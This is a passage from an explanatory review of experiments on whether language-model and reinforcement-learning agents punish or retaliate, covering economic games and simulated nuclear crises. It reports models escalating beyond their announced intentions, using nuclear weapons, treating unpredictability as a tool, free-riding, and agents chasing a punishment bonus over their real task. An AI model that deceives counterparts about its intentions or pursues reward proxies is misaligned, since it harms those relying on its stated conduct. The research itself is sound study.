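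*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness or disgust in models before showing them unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and most of the models then rejected more offers, as people in those moods do. The researchers note that the game and its emotional effects are well known, so the models' training data may include these findings.

In a repeated game, retaliation can be self-interested. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperators, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. Defecting on a defector raises one's own payoff in this game, so the difference shows how well the models protected themselves, not whether Gemini was trying to make its opponents lose.

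*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes nearer to separating the two. Its agents choose quantities, like the competing firms in earlier examples, and each agent's profit is its output times the difference between 15 and the combined output. Cooperation means producing 3.75 each. In round 6 the researchers raised one side's output to 5.625, and the other agent responded with 5. Its most profitable response would have been about 4.69. Producing 5 instead lowered its own profit by about 0.1 and the defector's by about 1.8.

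A mildly vengeful firm would do this, but 5 is also the ordinary competitive output, which each firm produces when both pursue their own profit, so the agent may just have gone back to competing. It returned to 3.75 as soon as the other side cut its output. Near the end of the game, one agent defected slightly by producing 4.5. In the final round its counterpart produced 5.25, which is the most profitable response to 4.5 and less than a vengeful agent would have produced.

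### Groups that can punish their members

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated the public goods experiment with six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four agents each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put in a common pot. In one version, they could then punish each other anonymously, spending 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. In experiments with people, this option raised contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15.

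| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment for each token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and given in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
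| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Contributions fell slightly at every size. Three of the models punished generous members more than stingy ones, and only the largest clearly punished stingy members more. Some people also punish cooperators, perhaps to get back at whoever punished them, but agents who were punished did not punish more afterward (last column). Teo concludes that they do not retaliate from one round to the next.

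The design may not have allowed them to. In the punishment prompts that Teo prints, an agent learns only what each member contributed in that round. If it saw nothing else, it had no record of having been punished and so nothing to avenge. The printed contribution prompts do not mention a punishment stage either, so the agents may not have known about any punishment that could deter them. Some answers also failed to parse, and the program counted these as no punishment, which would push a real correlation toward zero.

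Teo's results also complicate tests that rely on a last round. The largest model usually contributed as much as before even when the prompt announced the final round. An agent that ignores the end of the game may punish in the last round out of habit, so last-round punishment counts as evidence only if the model also changes its other behaviour near the end. Stronger models seem to do this, since Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which models defected in the last round. But they may also be less willing to contribute at all. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which let models punish or reward each other, found that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games.

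Groups of agents also seem slow to adopt rules that require punishment. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, put six copies of GPT-OSS-120B into a public goods game, a grid world where they gathered resources, and a trading market. Every ten turns the agents could propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members should pay to punish each other. An automated search, which varied the rules and kept those that worked best, did find such a rule for the public goods game. It required each agent to spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. Groups with the rules found by the search scored 0.472 on a measure that combined productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.336 for groups without rules.

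Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions on their own members. The evidence is weaker than the total of 30 runs suggests, because only the ten public goods runs let agents pay to fine one another. The groups proposed penalties, such as 5% for contributing too little, but none that a member would have to pay to impose. Paying to punish was also risky, because every ten rounds an overseer removed the poorest player.

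The evolved rule was a fixed policy and did not adapt when contributing became harmful. When the researchers lowered the pool's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, every token contributed lost value, but the rule still required agents to contribute everything and fine those who did not. Groups under this rule scored 0.477, below both the groups that wrote their own rules (0.536) and those that had none (0.513).

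### Agents that designers built or told to punish

Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, rarely discover useful punishment on their own. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested several standard learning methods in four simulated environments where agents could give up some of their own reward to reduce other agents' rewards. With most of the methods, the agents still failed to cooperate.

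Their own method therefore includes punishment. One part learns which actions by others would reduce the agent's reward. Another sets the fine in proportion to the severity of the defection, and sets the probability that the agent imposes it. That probability is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishing failed to reduce the other agent's defections. If punishment failed in one period out of four, for example, the probability is 75%. Agents trained this way cooperated in all four environments.

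Under this formula, punishment is instrumental and stops when it no longer works. Against an opponent who always defects, the probability of punishment falls to zero after the first two periods. Other agents could exploit this by continuing to defect, just as Other could exploit a program that spared people whom punishment would never deter. This risk did not appear when the agents trained with each other, because they soon stopped defecting.

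The same experiments also tested something closer to a taste for punishing. Tang and colleagues compared their method with two others that give agents an extra reward for punishing, separate from what they earn in the environment. In one environment, agents collect coins, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents trained with one of the two reward methods ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Agents trained with the other neglected their real task in three of the four environments and did worse than ordinary learners that could punish but received no bonus for it.

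The agents received the bonus for punishing whether or not they had been wronged, so they had an appetite for punishing rather than vengefulness. Still, this shows that rewarding punishment can lead an agent to pursue something other than its material gain. If selection had acted on these agents' real earnings, they would have died out.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) added selection among strategies. Eight agents, all running on Llama-3-70B, split restaurant bills in groups of four, which tempts each diner to order the expensive meal. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies: cooperate and punish defectors, cooperate and punish both defectors and those who failed to punish, cooperate without punishing anyone, or defect until punished. After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with another agent's and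 might adopt that agent's strategy. If the other had earned 2 more, it switched about 88% of the time.

When the researchers let the model choose the size of the penalties, the defectors' strategy took over. When punishing took 1 from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the target, the punishing strategies displaced it in all four simulations. The model's choices always matched the strategy in its prompt, so the experiment measures how punitive policies spread by copying, not the model's own preferences. The researchers ran only one simulation of eight agents for each setting, so chance may also explain some of the differences.

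### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Leading models have also threatened each other with retaliation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and separately chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

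Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions. At higher levels, it went further than announced in at least 60% of its actions and almost never did less. By contrast, when others defied their threats, people in the $20 game failed to punish more than half the time. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and practised it. Its opponents believed it, escalated, and won all of those games, although GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal. As Schelling's account implies, the ability to retaliate is of little use if the other side does not expect retaliation.

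Opponents usually did not back down even when they believed the threats. They reduced their own escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that involved tactical weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deterrence worked mostly for models that had already shown they would follow through. The commitment argument depends on targets giving way when defiance would leave them worse off, which these models rarely did.

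Payne suggests that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, both copies were highly credible to each other, and they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other and lasted the full 40 turns. With one game per pair, the model's temperament explains the difference at least as well as credibility does.

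Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games with a deadline, it won 6 of 8 against other models. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, which a random accident in the simulation escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2 was losing at the time, but the strike was not clearly revenge, because it could still have won the game. To test for revenge, an experimenter would have to offer the losing side one last strike after the result was settled.

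Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and only the side that escalated knew it had done so unintentionally. A model that retaliated might therefore have been responding to a mistake, as a vengeful Self does when Other makes one in the trust game.

### What the prompts may have supplied

Few of these experiments remove every instrumental reason to punish, and several supply the punitive disposition themselves:

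| Experiment | Last round or single meeting? | Secret? | Net cost? | Likely source of the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, except when the price is 0 | Model and assigned personality |
| Cross and colleagues, private condition | In effect, as the next partner knows nothing | Yes | Yes | Model and assigned personality |
| Teo | Only in round 10 | Yes | Yes | Model |
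| *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* | Final round | No | Slight, and only earlier | Model |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Not tested separately | Not specified | 1 token or more | Rule found by search |
| Tang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Training method |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Not tested separately | No | Yes | Strategy in the prompt |
| Payne | Deadline, but a strike could still win | No | Not necessarily | Model and assigned leader |

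Even in the two best designs, assigned personalities may explain some of the agents' behavior. Liu and colleagues gave each agent the profile of a real participant, including a score for how strongly that person reacted to injustice. A model given such a score may punish to fit the profile. In Payne's simulated crises, Gemini often described its unpredictability as a useful tool, which sounds like Schelling's advice to appear irrational, but the prompt had already introduced one of the leaders as unpredictable.

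In Teo's game, calling the same sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" changed contributions, but not consistently in one direction. Varying the wording does not rule out the possibility that models are familiar with the game itself. The game in Liu and colleagues' study adapts a well-known experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, and a model trained on descriptions of such experiments may reproduce the published result or the answer it treats as correct.

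*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a game that could be adapted into a better test. The model and another player are each supposed to have $25, but the other player takes an extra $15. The model can then pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Experimenters could disguise the game as an unfamiliar business problem, leave out the personality, keep the model's choice secret and vary the $5 price. They could also let the model spend the $5 to recover part of its own loss instead. A model that only objected to the unfairness would choose to recover its money, whereas a vengeful one might still prefer to make the other player lose money.
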